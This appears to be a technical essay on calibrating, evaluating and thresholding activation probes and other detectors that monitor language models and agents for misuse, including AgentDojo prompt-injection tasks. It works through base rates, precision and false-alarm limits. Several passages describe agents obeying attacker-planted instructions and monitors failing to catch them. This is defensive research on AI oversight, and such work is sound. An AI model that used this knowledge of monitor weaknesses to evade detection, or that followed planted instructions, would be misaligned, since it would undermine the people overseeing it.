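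The experiment compares methods at the same class ratio, so it does not show whether balanced training is better than imbalanced training. A 5% share of positives is also high for a monitor that looks for rare misuse. The selection procedure picked sparse-autoencoder probes more often at extreme ratios, even though they did not improve the test results, so a validation set with few positives is probably a poor guide to which probe is best.

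### Calibration after balancing

The best evidence on how balancing affects calibration comes from medicine, where logistic regression usually has a few inputs instead of thousands. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) simulated datasets of 2,500 or 5,000 patients with 3 to 24 predictors. They balanced the classes by discarding negatives, duplicating positives or generating synthetic positives, and compared the resulting models with models trained on the original data.

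Balancing did not systematically improve AUROC in any of the 24 scenarios. Discarding negatives often reduced it, especially when positives were rare, the dataset was small and there were many predictors. This agrees with the results on Enron-Spam and MASK, where discarding negatives also loses information that helps with ranking.

The effect on the constant was close to what the prior offset predicts. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the calibration intercept, which is the constant a in the equation above when the slope is fixed at 1. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high on average.

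| Share of positives | Prior offset from balanced data | Median calibration intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

Without balancing, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Refitting only the constant on the original training data repaired the balanced models almost completely in all but one scenario. In that scenario, discarding negatives left about 25 patients in each class for 24 predictors. The classes were often separable, and the unpenalised regression failed to converge. The penalised version did not have this problem.

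The slope behaved differently from the constant. When negatives were discarded, unpenalised models often had slopes well below 1 because they had fewer patients to learn from. Penalised models had good median slopes, but their slopes varied a lot between simulated datasets. A developer who trains only one probe could therefore get a slope that is too high or too low.

Duplicating positives and generating synthetic ones also pushed the slope below 1, even with a penalty. A likely reason is that 2,475 positives copied from 25 real ones are not independent. If copies of the same patient are in both the training and validation parts of a cross-validation, the test is too easy and selects a penalty that is too weak. Splitting the data before duplicating texts to train a probe prevents this overlap.

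The team also trained models on real data to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. The training set had 2,695 women, 518 of them with malignant tumours, and the models used three predictors. AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.80 with or without balancing. Discarding negatives moved the intercept of the unpenalised model from 0.06 to −1.50, close to the prior offset of −1.44 for the training data. It also lowered the slope, from 0.99 to 0.85 without a penalty and from 1.03 to 0.93 with one, even though there were hundreds of positives and only three predictors.

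Van den Goorbergh and colleagues did not test class weights, which are common for probes. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, a 2025 systematic review, describes a model that gave people who died by suicide a weight of 124/125 and everyone else a weight of 1/125. According to the review, the weights' effect is visible in the model's calibration curves.

If a probe's calibration slope is wrong, it has to be corrected before the prior offset can give the right probability. Suppose a probe has a training rate of one half and its logits are exactly twice as large as they should be, so its calibration slope is 0.5. It gives a message with a logit of 6 a probability of 0.998, but the correct logit on balanced data is 3, which is a probability of 0.95. At a deployment rate of 1%, the prior offset is −4.60, so the correct probability is 0.17. If the developer adds the offset without first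 halving the logit, the result is 0.80.

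## Precision and false alarms when positives are rare

Many monitors only compare the probe's score with a fixed threshold and raise an alarm when the score is higher, so a badly calibrated probe can still be useful if the threshold suits its scores. But when positives are rare, most of the alarms may be false.

It is tempting to conclude that the probe's false-positive rate (FPR) has risen, but under pure label shift it hasn't. If the negatives in real traffic resemble those in the test set, a fixed threshold flags the same share of them. The true-positive rate (TPR) stays the same for the same reason. Precision does change:

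precision = π_d · TPR / [π_d · TPR + (1 − π_d) · FPR]

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is positive and flagged. The denominator adds the share that is negative and flagged.

In the example with normal scores, the default threshold of 0.5 flags 87.8% of positives and 12.2% of negatives. On a million messages, this gives:

| Deployment rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
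| 50% | 439,000 | 61,000 | 88% |
| 1% | 8,780 | 120,800 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 878 | 121,900 | 0.7% |
| 0.01% | 88 | 122,000 | 0.07% |

The number of false alarms only doubles between the first row and the last, because negatives go from half the traffic to nearly all of it. Precision falls mainly because true alarms become so rare. If the share of positives in deployment fell from 1% to 0.01%, a team that tracked only the total number of alarms would barely notice.

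Written with odds, the formula is simpler:

precision / (1 − precision) = [π_d / (1 − π_d)] × [TPR / FPR]

An alarm from this probe multiplies the odds that a message is positive by 7.2, the ratio of its true-positive rate (87.8%) to its false-positive rate (12.2%), however rare positives are. If 1% of messages in deployment are positive, an alarm raises the odds from 1:99 to 7.2:99. For half of all alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate must equal the true-positive rate multiplied by the odds before the alarm. If 0.1% of messages are positive, a probe that catches 87.8% of them can meet this condition only by flagging about 0.09% of negatives.

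### Measured deployment rates

Developers seldom publish how often the things they monitor for occur. An exception is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which gives estimates for three kinds of conversation:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
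| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide measure slightly different things, because the message figure also includes suicidal thoughts and implicit signs. OpenAI warns that all the estimates may change materially, since small differences in how it measures such rare events can have a large effect. It also compares measuring them to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. If such a test caught every case and wrongly flagged one healthy person in a thousand, about 9% of the people it flagged would be ill.

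Other properties are more common. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that detect made-up references in scientific papers, cite an audit that found fabricated citations in 53 (1.1%) of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. To calculate precision, they assume that 2% of citations are fabricated, which is probably too high. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the share of citations that are fabricated should be well below the share of papers that contain one, unless the audit missed most fabricated citations.

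The deployment rate therefore depends on what the developer counts. In OpenAI's figures, signs of psychosis or mania are seven times as common among users as among messages. The false-positive rate depends on the unit too, because a user who sends many messages gives the probe many chances to raise a false alarm. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works out how these chances add up. If a harmless task involves n checks, each with false-positive rate p, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

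1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the false positive rate p is 5% per check and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation is 40% after ten checks and 64% after twenty. But errors in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent. A novelist who writes about murder may set off the same probe repeatedly, so the false alarms fall on fewer people. Without assuming independence, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks can be anywhere from p to np (or to 1, if np is greater than 1).

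Suppose a probe for signs of psychosis or mania catches every positive message and wrongly flags one in a thousand negative ones. If 0.01% of messages are positive, which is OpenAI's figure, about 9% of flagged messages are positive. If each user sends 100 messages a week and the errors are independent, 9.5% of unaffected users get at least one false alarm that week. Only 0.07% of users are affected, so fewer than 1% of flagged users are affected. A team that reviews users instead of messages therefore needs a much lower false-positive rate per message.

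One of Gao's experiments shows that a probe can rank single attempts well and still perform poorly on whole tasks, the unit that matters. He probed a Qwen2.5-7B agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls, and let the agent attempt each task ten times. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across single attempts. He then set a threshold meant to limit false alarms to at most 5% of tasks, counting a task if any of its safe attempts raised an alarm. At that threshold, the probe caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent carried out the planted instruction at least once. Gao had decided before the experiment to require 40 such tasks, and he labels the evidence insufficient. Still, this result would be very unlikely if the probe's true detection rate were above 8%.

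### Precision of a high-stakes probe

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes to recognise conversations in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained on about 8,000 paired examples from GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets of 86 to 2,984 cases each, including real user conversations and medical records. Before balancing the classes, they discarded cases that GPT-4o had rated as middling in stakes or labelled with low confidence.

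At a 1% false-positive rate, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best of the language models they compared it with caught 55%. With those rates, the formula gives the following precision:

| Deployment rate | Best probe | Best language model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83% | 86% |
| 1% | 30% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 5% |

Switching to the language model improves precision far less than a tenfold rise in the deployment rate would. It is unclear which row applies. People often ask chatbots about their health and money, so high-stakes conversations in this broad sense could well make up more than 1% of traffic. A developer looking for only the most dangerous conversations would be closer to the bottom row.

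All three rows may be too optimistic, because the team removed ambiguous cases from the test sets. Real traffic includes borderline messages, and a probe is more likely to flag a borderline negative than a clear one. The 43% also comes from the probe's ROC curve on the test data, so it assumes a threshold that gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%. A developer has to choose the threshold before seeing the traffic and may get a different rate.

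McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither the probes nor most of the language models could serve as standalone monitors where false positives directly affect users. They suggest using the probes as a first filter at a false-positive rate of 20–40%, which lets many more of the positives through to a second, more expensive monitor. If 1% of messages are high-stakes and the filter passes 20% of the rest, precision is at most 4.8%, even if the probe catches every positive. The filter could still be worthwhile, because the second monitor would read only about a fifth of the traffic, and positives would be almost five times as common there as in the full traffic. At the stricter 1% false-positive rate, the second monitor would read only 1.4% of the traffic, but the filter would miss 57% of the positives.

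Gao tested another monitor on the same benchmark. It combined activations with features of the visible text and had an AUROC of 0.957. It caught 64% of the high-stakes cases at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, and 74% at one set for 10%. If the thresholds gave those false-alarm rates in deployment and 1% of cases there were high-stakes, precision would be 11% at the first threshold and 7% at the second.

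### Ordinary negatives and hard negatives

The false-positive rate is an average over all the negatives in the test set, and some negatives look much more like positives than others. The clearest measurements of how much this matters come from detectors that do not use activations. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) study classifiers that use the record of an agent's tool calls to predict whether an attacker has taken control of the agent.

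One paper examined eleven published evaluations of detectors for attacks and other anomalies. In test sets that contained both normal and anomalous cases, the anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The paper's targeted searches may have missed some evaluations, but the pattern matches the balanced test sets common for probes.

They then trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a benchmark of synthetic agent sessions. Their test set had 831 attacked sessions and 825 negatives. Of the negatives, 600 were ordinary sessions and 225 were hard negatives, which are harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. They set each detector's threshold so that the detector flagged 80% of the attacks in the training data.

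One detector, a logistic regression on the tools the agent called and how it behaved, had an AUROC of 0.879. It caught 77.1% of the attacks in the test set and flagged 19.2% of the negatives, so about 80% of its alerts there were attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, it would produce 203 alerts per thousand sessions, of which only about 15 would be attacks, a precision of 0.076. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.004.

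The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary negatives but 38.7% of hard ones. The composition of the negatives therefore changes its precision even when the attack rate stays at 2%:

| Negatives in the traffic | False-positive rate | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ordinary | 11.8% | 0.117 |
| 27% hard, as in the test set | 19.2% | 0.076 |
| All hard | 38.7% | 0.039 |

Precision varies threefold between the first row and the last. If all the negatives were ordinary, the attack rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to change precision as much.

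A probe's measured false-positive rate can be too high or too low for real traffic, depending on how the developer built the test set. Minimal pairs supply mostly hard negatives, because each negative closely matches a positive. A false-positive rate measured on them is probably too high for traffic that consists mainly of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. Removing ambiguous cases, as McKenzie's team did, has the opposite effect. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) sensibly recommend that tests of deepfake defences state the base rate behind each precision figure. They also recommend that each test include harmless interactions matched to the attacks. Such a test shows whether a defence can tell an urgent request from a fraudulent one, but it would understate precision on ordinary calls.

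### Reweighting a balanced test set

Under label shift, a developer can estimate precision at the deployment rate from a balanced test set by measuring the true-positive and false-positive rates and putting them into the precision formula. Weighting the test cases is equivalent and also works for other measures. If positives make up a share π_test of the test set and π_d of deployment cases, each positive gets weight π_d / π_test and each negative gets weight (1 − π_d) / (1 − π_test).

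In the invented test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives from earlier, the probe flagged 90 positives and 5 negatives. If positives make up 1% of deployment cases, each positive gets a weight of 0.02 and each negative a weight of 1.98. The 90 true alarms then count as 1.8 and the 5 false alarms as 9.9, so precision is 1.8/11.7, or 15%, instead of the 95% measured on the balanced set. The same weights also work for a calibration curve or a Brier score.

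Reweighting can also change which detector looks best. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is a common way to compare classifiers. An appendix to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), an interpretability paper, gives a version for any chosen class frequency π:

F1 = 2 · TPR / [2 · TPR + ((1 − π) / π) · FPR + (1 − TPR)]

Two of the citation checkers that Kim and colleagues tested swap ranks on F1 score when fabricated references are rare. On their benchmark, where 54% of the references are fabricated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 catches 91.6% of the fabrications and wrongly flags 16.1% of the real references, for an F1 score of 0.89. Gemini 2.5 Pro catches 47.6% and wrongly flags 5.0%, for an F1 score of 0.63. If these detection and false-flag rates stayed the same but only 2% of references were fabricated, the F1 scores would be 0.19 for Claude and 0.24 for Gemini.

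A ranking by precision alone would not have changed. As Kim and colleagues point out, the base rate cancels when two tools are compared, so the tool with the higher ratio of true-positive rate to false-positive rate has the higher precision at every base rate. Gemini's ratio is 9.5 and Claude's is 5.7. But precision does not account for the fabrications Gemini misses, and a conference that cared most about catching fabrications might still prefer Claude.

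These comparisons all depend on a single threshold. Average precision summarises many thresholds. To calculate it, one lowers the threshold step by step and averages the precision at each step, weighted by how much recall that step adds. On a balanced test set, a classifier that guesses at random scores about 0.5. At a deployment rate of 1% it would score about 0.01, so the balanced figure is no guide to performance in use. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, note that this dependence also makes it hard to compare a model's results between time periods or groups with different class frequencies. Their solution is to calculate the measure for one fixed reference frequency. Abbasi and colleagues apply it to low attack rates:

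weighted average precision = Σ_k (TPR_k − TPR_{k−1}) · precision_k

where precision_k is the precision at the k-th threshold, calculated from the formula with the chosen deployment rate. The table compares their logistic regression with a small recurrent network that reads the sequence of tool calls.

| Measure | Logistic regression | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| Weighted average precision at 10% | 0.523 | 0.699 |
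| Weighted average precision at 2% | 0.232 | 0.382 |
| Weighted average precision at 1% | 0.156 | 0.265 |

At an attack rate of 1%, the network's weighted average precision is 70% higher, although the two AUROC values look close. The network flags 4.5% of negatives at its threshold, compared with 19.2%, and the false-positive rate matters most when attacks are rare.

Another way to imitate a low deployment rate is to discard positives until the test set has the right proportions, but this wastes data. To reach a 2% attack rate with 825 negatives, Abbasi's team could have kept only about 17 of its 831 attacks. An earlier version of the study discarded positives, and its confidence interval for the logistic regression's weighted average precision at a 2% attack rate was 2.46 times as wide as the one from reweighting.

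### Low calibration error from a useless probe

Reweighting corrects the class frequencies in a measure, but expected calibration error can still mislead when positives are rare. Kim and colleagues describe a value below 0.05 as excellent. If 1% of messages in deployment are positive, a probe that always outputs 0.01 has an expected calibration error of zero. One that always outputs zero has an error of 0.01, and one that always outputs 0.05, five times the true rate, has an error of 0.04. All three would count as excellent, although none of them can distinguish positive messages from negative ones.

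When positives are rare, nearly all cases belong in the lowest bin, where the gap can hardly be large. Errors at high scores, where the alarms are, barely affect the weighted average. Imagine a probe that picks 1% of messages at random, scores them 0.99 and gives all the others a score of zero. Only 1% of the messages it is almost certain about are positive, but its expected calibration error is 0.02:

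0.01 × |0.01 − 0.99| + 0.99 × |0.01 − 0| ≈ 0.02

A developer can detect the random probe by comparing its Brier score with that of a constant prediction. Always predicting 0.01 scores 0.0099, while the random probe scores 0.0196, about twice as bad. The developer can also check calibration among the flagged messages alone, where the problem is obvious if the probe's average probability is 0.99 and only 1% of the messages are positive.

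### How many negatives a test needs

When positives are rare in deployment, a small test set gives a poor estimate of precision, because precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, and a low false-positive rate is hard to measure. In the invented test set of 200 messages, the probe flagged 5 of 100 negatives, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate of 1.6% to 11.3%. If 1% of deployment messages are positive and recall is fixed at 90%, precision could be anywhere from 7% to 36%. Uncertainty in recall matters much less. The probe caught 90 of 100 positives, so the interval for recall is about 82% to 95%, which gives a precision of 14% to 16% if the false-positive rate is fixed at 5%.

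A test with no false positives at all may look conclusive, but it only puts an upper limit on the rate. If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent negatives is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 500 negatives and no false positive, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6%. For a probe that catches 90% of positives, this leaves a wide range of possible precision:

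| Deployment rate | Lowest precision consistent with the test | Negatives needed to show at least 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | about 330 |
| 0.1% | 13% | about 3,300 |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | about 33,300 |

The last column assumes that the probe flags none of the negatives. A single false positive raises the requirement by more than half.

In tests by Abbasi and colleagues, one detector, a classifier based on word frequencies, flagged none of the 825 negatives. They report an upper limit of 0.4% for its false-positive rate and a precision of at least 0.77 at a 2% attack rate. With the same limit, precision at a 0.1% attack rate could be as low as about 0.16. They attribute the near-perfect result to the templates used to generate the synthetic sessions, so a larger test set of the same kind would not have made the result more relevant to real traffic.

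Gao uses the same calculation to decide whether a calibration set is large enough to set a threshold. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5% requires at least 59 independent negatives, and showing that it is below 10% requires at least 29. One of his experiments had only 23, so he reported that no threshold could be certified, even though the measured false-positive rate was zero. The negatives need to be independent because fifty paraphrases of the same harmless request provide little more information than one.

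The same problem affects detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. In McKenzie's smallest test set, which has about 43 negatives, the detection rate depends almost entirely on the highest negative score. The largest test set has about 1,490 negatives, so about 15 score above the threshold.

Negatives are easy to find when positives are rare, because almost every message in a random sample of real traffic is negative. Such a sample also has the natural mix of ordinary and hard cases. Let f be the share of this traffic that the probe flags. The false-positive rate can't be higher than f / (1 − π_d), and precision can't be higher than π_d / f, because the probe can't flag more positives than there are. Suppose a probe flags 300 of 100,000 messages and the deployment rate π_d is 0.1%. Ignoring sampling error, its false-positive rate is between 0.2% and 0.3% and its precision is at most 33%.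 The developer can calculate these limits without labelling any messages, but needs at least a rough estimate of the deployment rate.

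## Setting the decision threshold

When positives are rare in practice, 0.5 is usually the wrong threshold for a probe trained on balanced data. Developers who know roughly how common positives are can calculate a better threshold from that frequency and the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Otherwise, they can set a limit on the false-positive rate and find the threshold using only negative examples.

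### Costs of misses and false alarms

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the cost-based rule. Let C_FA be the extra cost of flagging a negative instead of leaving it alone, and C_miss the extra cost of leaving a positive alone instead of flagging it. If a message has probability p of being positive, leaving it alone has an expected cost of p · C_miss and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FA. Flagging is cheaper when

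p / (1 − p) > C_FA / C_miss

The rule needs the true probability in deployment. The raw logit z_t of a probe calibrated on balanced data lacks the prior offset, so the developer has to move the threshold instead and flag a message when

z_t > log(C_FA / C_miss) + log((1 − π_d) / π_d)

If 1% of messages are positive, the second term is 4.595. The two terms then cancel, making 0.5 the right threshold, only if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm. For example, suppose a developer pays $2 to review each flagged message, and catching an attack prevents $200 of damage. A false alarm costs $2, and a miss costs $198, which is the $200 of damage minus the $2 saved on review. The ratio is 99, so this developer should keep the threshold at 0.5.

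With other costs, the best threshold can be far from 0.5. The table applies the rule to the example with normal scores, at a deployment rate of 1%.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 21% | 0.09% | 71% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 57% | 1.6% | 27% |
| 99 | 0.5 | 88% | 12% | 6.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 98% | 43% | 2.2% |

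The deployment rate matters as much as the relative harm of misses and false alarms. If the rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, the developer who considers a miss as bad as ten false alarms would have to raise the threshold from 0.91 to 0.99.

A bad threshold can make a good probe worse than no probe. If 1% of messages in deployment are positive, a thousand messages contain ten positives, so having no probe means ten misses. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe misses about one positive but raises 121 false alarms, for a total of 122 errors. At 0.99, the best threshold if misses and false alarms are equally bad, it misses about eight and raises about one false alarm. That total is just under nine, only an eighth fewer errors than with no probe. At 0.5, the probe is better than nothing only if a miss is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

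The harm from an error can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above 2.1%. A developer who could estimate the possible harm from each message could vary a probe's threshold in the same way.

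### Balancing as a hidden choice of costs

Elkan also proves that changing the training data can produce the same decisions. Multiplying the number of negatives by p* / (1 − p*) makes a threshold of 0.5 act like a threshold of p* on the true probability. If 1% of the original data are positive, balancing the classes multiplies the negatives by 1/99, which corresponds to a p* of 0.01. A team that balances such data and then uses a threshold of 0.5 is therefore treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without noticing.

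Elkan advises against adjusting the class ratio for this purpose. He found that the ratio has little effect on what Bayesian classifiers and decision trees learn, so he recommends training on the data as they are and calculating decisions from the probabilities. His argument does not cover logistic regression, where the ratio can change the probe's direction if the true log-odds are not linear. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* shows that, with unlimited data, thresholding the fitted probabilities is the best strategy if the model can represent the true probabilities. If it can't, the best model depends on the cost ratio, and the paper recommends weighting the training loss by the costs. This is a reason to consider weighting for linear probes, at least when there are enough positives to estimate a different direction reliably.

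### Choosing the threshold on labelled data

The threshold formula also assumes a calibrated probe. Suppose a probe's logits are twice as large as they should be. With equal costs and a 1% deployment rate, the formula gives a threshold logit of 4.595, but the correct threshold for this probe is 9.19. A message at 4.595 has only a 9% chance of being positive.

Elkan discusses this problem for naive Bayes classifiers, whose probabilities are usually too extreme although they tend to rank cases correctly. He suggests finding the threshold empirically. For a probe, the developer can measure the false-negative rate (FNR, the share of positives missed) and the false-positive rate at every possible threshold on labelled held-out data, and choose the threshold with the lowest expected cost per message:

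π_d · C_miss · FNR + (1 − π_d) · C_FA · FPR

This method works with a balanced test set and does not require calibrated scores, but it needs many negatives. On a test set of 100 positives and 100 negatives, with equal costs and a 1% deployment rate, one false positive counts as much as 99 missed positives. The best threshold on such a set will almost always be at or just above the highest score among the negatives, so a single negative message with an unusually high score can determine the probe's recall.

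Kramár and colleagues used a similar method for the Gemini probes. They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with these weights:

| Error | Weight |
|---|---|
| Flagging an ordinary prompt | 50 |
| Missing an attack | 5 |
| Flagging a harmless prompt about cybersecurity | 2 |

The validation data for this step contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so in practice the threshold minimised 50 · FPR + 5 · FNR. For a probe calibrated on balanced data, a weight ratio of 10 puts the threshold at a score of 0.91.

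These weights combine the costs and the deployment rate in one number. Comparing them with the expected cost gives

(1 − π_d) · C_FA / (π_d · C_miss) = 10

The weights would imply that a miss is about ten times as bad as a false alarm if 1% of prompts were attacks, and about a thousand times as bad if 0.01% were. Kramár and colleagues justify the weights partly by saying that "true negatives are very rare", presumably meaning attacks. Stating the assumed attack rate separately from how bad each error is would let a team update the threshold when its estimate of the rate changes.

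They had earlier used a weight of 1 for missed attacks but changed it because the probes missed too many. The table shows the error rates under both sets of weights for the probe design they selected for further experiments.

| Test data and error | Weight of 5 for misses | Weight of 1 for misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.21% |
| Harmless short cybersecurity prompts flagged | 6.7% | 2.0% |
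| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26% | 39% |
| Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro hid in a story missed | 42% | 70% |

Some of the difference may come from the probe itself, because the team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted validation error. The trade-off is still clear. If one message in a thousand were a short attack and the rest resembled the ordinary test prompts, precision would be 12% with the first set of weights and 28% with the second.

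The team used ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for validation and ordinary prompts about coding for the test. They chose this mismatch to show how a threshold works on traffic unlike the data used to set it. This makes the measured error rates more believable, but the threshold is probably not the best for either kind of traffic.

### A limit on the false-positive rate

A team often knows how many false alarms it can handle before it knows how common attacks are. If it processes a million messages a day and can review a thousand false alarms, it needs a false-positive rate of at most about 0.1%. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* describes the classical version of this approach, the Neyman-Pearson method, which treats the class frequencies as unknown and selects the rule that detects the most positives while keeping the false-positive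 rate below a limit α. The optimal rule is to flag a case when its likelihood ratio exceeds some constant. Because the logit of a probe calibrated on balanced data is the log of a likelihood ratio, the best rule based on that probe's score is a threshold on the score.

A developer can set the threshold using only negatives. *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* does this with a procedure that works for any classifier that produces scores. The procedure sets the threshold on held-out negatives and uses held-out positives only to measure how many the classifier misses. The threshold is unaffected when the class ratio in the sample differs from the one in the population, whereas the usual approach of minimising overall error fails.

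Gao applies the same method to activation probes and credits it to Tong, Feng and Li (2018). The developer collects m independent negatives not used for training, sorts their scores from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold at the r-th highest score, T_r. The probe then flags only messages that score strictly above T_r.

When r = 1, the threshold is the highest score among the negatives, and the calculation is the same as for a test with no false positives. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most α, the developer needs

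m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

The true rate exceeds α only if fewer than r of the m negatives came from the top α of the score distribution. The true rate therefore follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution, whose mean is r / (m + 1). The developer chooses the largest r that keeps the 95th percentile of this distribution at or below α. This result holds for any continuous score distribution, and tied scores can only lower the false-positive rate.

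| Limit on the false-positive rate | Fewest independent negatives at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

With fewer negatives than this, no threshold taken from the data can guarantee the limit. If there are only just enough negatives, the threshold is usually stricter than necessary, which lowers recall. The next table shows how much recall is lost in the example with normal scores when the limit is 1%. Recall is calculated at the average false-positive rate.

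| Negatives | Threshold | Average false-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | Highest score | 0.33% | 35% |
| 1,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.50% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% | 47% |
| Unlimited | Exact 1% point | 1% | 50% |

If the developer uses a random sample of unlabelled traffic as the negatives, the few positives in it tend to score high, which raises the threshold. This hardly matters if 0.01% of traffic is positive and the limit on the false-positive rate is 1%. If 1% of traffic is positive, flagging the top 1% of traffic in the example would give a false-positive rate of about 0.6% and a recall of 42%, instead of 1% and 50%.

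A developer can set a false-positive limit without knowing the deployment rate, but needs that rate to judge whether the limit is sensible. In the example, a limit of 1% puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 15. If 1% of messages are positive, that threshold is best when a miss is 6.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If 0.01% are positive, it is best when a miss is about 670 times as bad.

### How well the limits hold in practice

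Gao tested thresholds chosen this way on four tasks. In McKenzie and colleagues' task, the probe had to recognise high-stakes messages. In another, it had to predict, before Llama-3.2-3B began its reply, whether the model would refuse the request. On AgentDojo, it had to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted by an attacker, and on ST-WebAgentBench, whether a browser agent would fail its task. The table gives the results for Gao's main activation probes.

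| Task | Negatives used for the threshold | False positives / positives caught, 5% limit | False positives / positives caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes messages | 69 | 1.0% / 50% | 2.0% / 65% |
| Refusals | 372 | 1.8% / 72% | 8.7% / 78% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0% / 5% | 18.7% / 53% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

On high-stakes messages, the probe had far fewer false positives than the limits allowed. With 69 negatives, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest negative score, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.4% on average. More negatives would have allowed a lower threshold and probably a higher recall. For refusals, about a fifth of the test requests were also in the training data. When Gao left them out, the probe still caught 71% and 77% of refusals.

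The 10% limit failed on AgentDojo. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, so the expected false-positive rate was about 5%, but 14 of the 75 tasks with a safe attempt (19%) set off an alarm. Gao calculates that the probability of a result this bad would be less than 0.2% if the negatives used to set the threshold came from the same distribution as those in the test. The guarantee depends on that condition, so using more negatives can't make up for a change in the traffic.

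The earlier failure to catch any of the 38 AgentDojo tasks in which the agent obeyed the attacker came from a probe that averaged activations over the whole request, while the main probe read only the last token. With the threshold for the 10% limit, the averaging probe had no false positives but caught only 11% of the positive tasks, while the main probe caught 53%. The averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.922 across single attempts, and the main probe had 0.803 across tasks. These figures aren't directly comparable, but a developer who picked the probe with the higher one would have caught fewer attacks.

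Gao also trained a refusal probe for false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false positives. This is weak evidence that such training helps, because he had already seen the test results, and a similar probe for the 5% limit caught only 57% instead of 72%.

The limit also has to apply to the right unit. False alarms add up over repeated checks, so a developer who wants at most 5% of harmless ten-step tasks to raise an alarm needs a limit of about 0.5% per step. That limit works even if the errors are not independent, but it requires at least 598 independent negatives. Gao instead treats each harmless task as one negative, using its highest score. This needs only 59 tasks for a 5% limit, and the scores within a task can be related in any way.

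A threshold set for tasks of one length does not suit tasks of another length, because the highest of ten scores is usually higher than a single score. In Gao's AgentDojo data, a monitor that used only visible text caught 36% of the positive tasks at the 5% limit when he counted one attempt per task, and 5% when he counted ten. These figures come from just 14 and 38 positive tasks, and he compared them only after the main test.

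Even when a limit on false alarms holds on average, some users may get most of them. At the 5% limit, the text monitor raised false alarms on 2.7% of the AgentDojo tasks overall, but on 14.3% of those set in Slack, a workplace chat program. The Slack figure is very uncertain because there were only two false alarms, both in Slack tasks. A developer who wants the limit to hold for each group needs enough negatives from each one.

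### Sending uncertain cases to a second monitor

With a single threshold, the probe classifies every message by itself. If a slower but more accurate monitor is available, the developer can use two thresholds. The probe then clears messages that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to the second monitor.

The costs determine where the two thresholds should be. Suppose the second monitor never makes mistakes and each check costs C_check. Sending it a message is worthwhile if a check costs less than either leaving the message alone or flagging it, which is true when

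C_check / C_miss < p < 1 − C_check / C_FA

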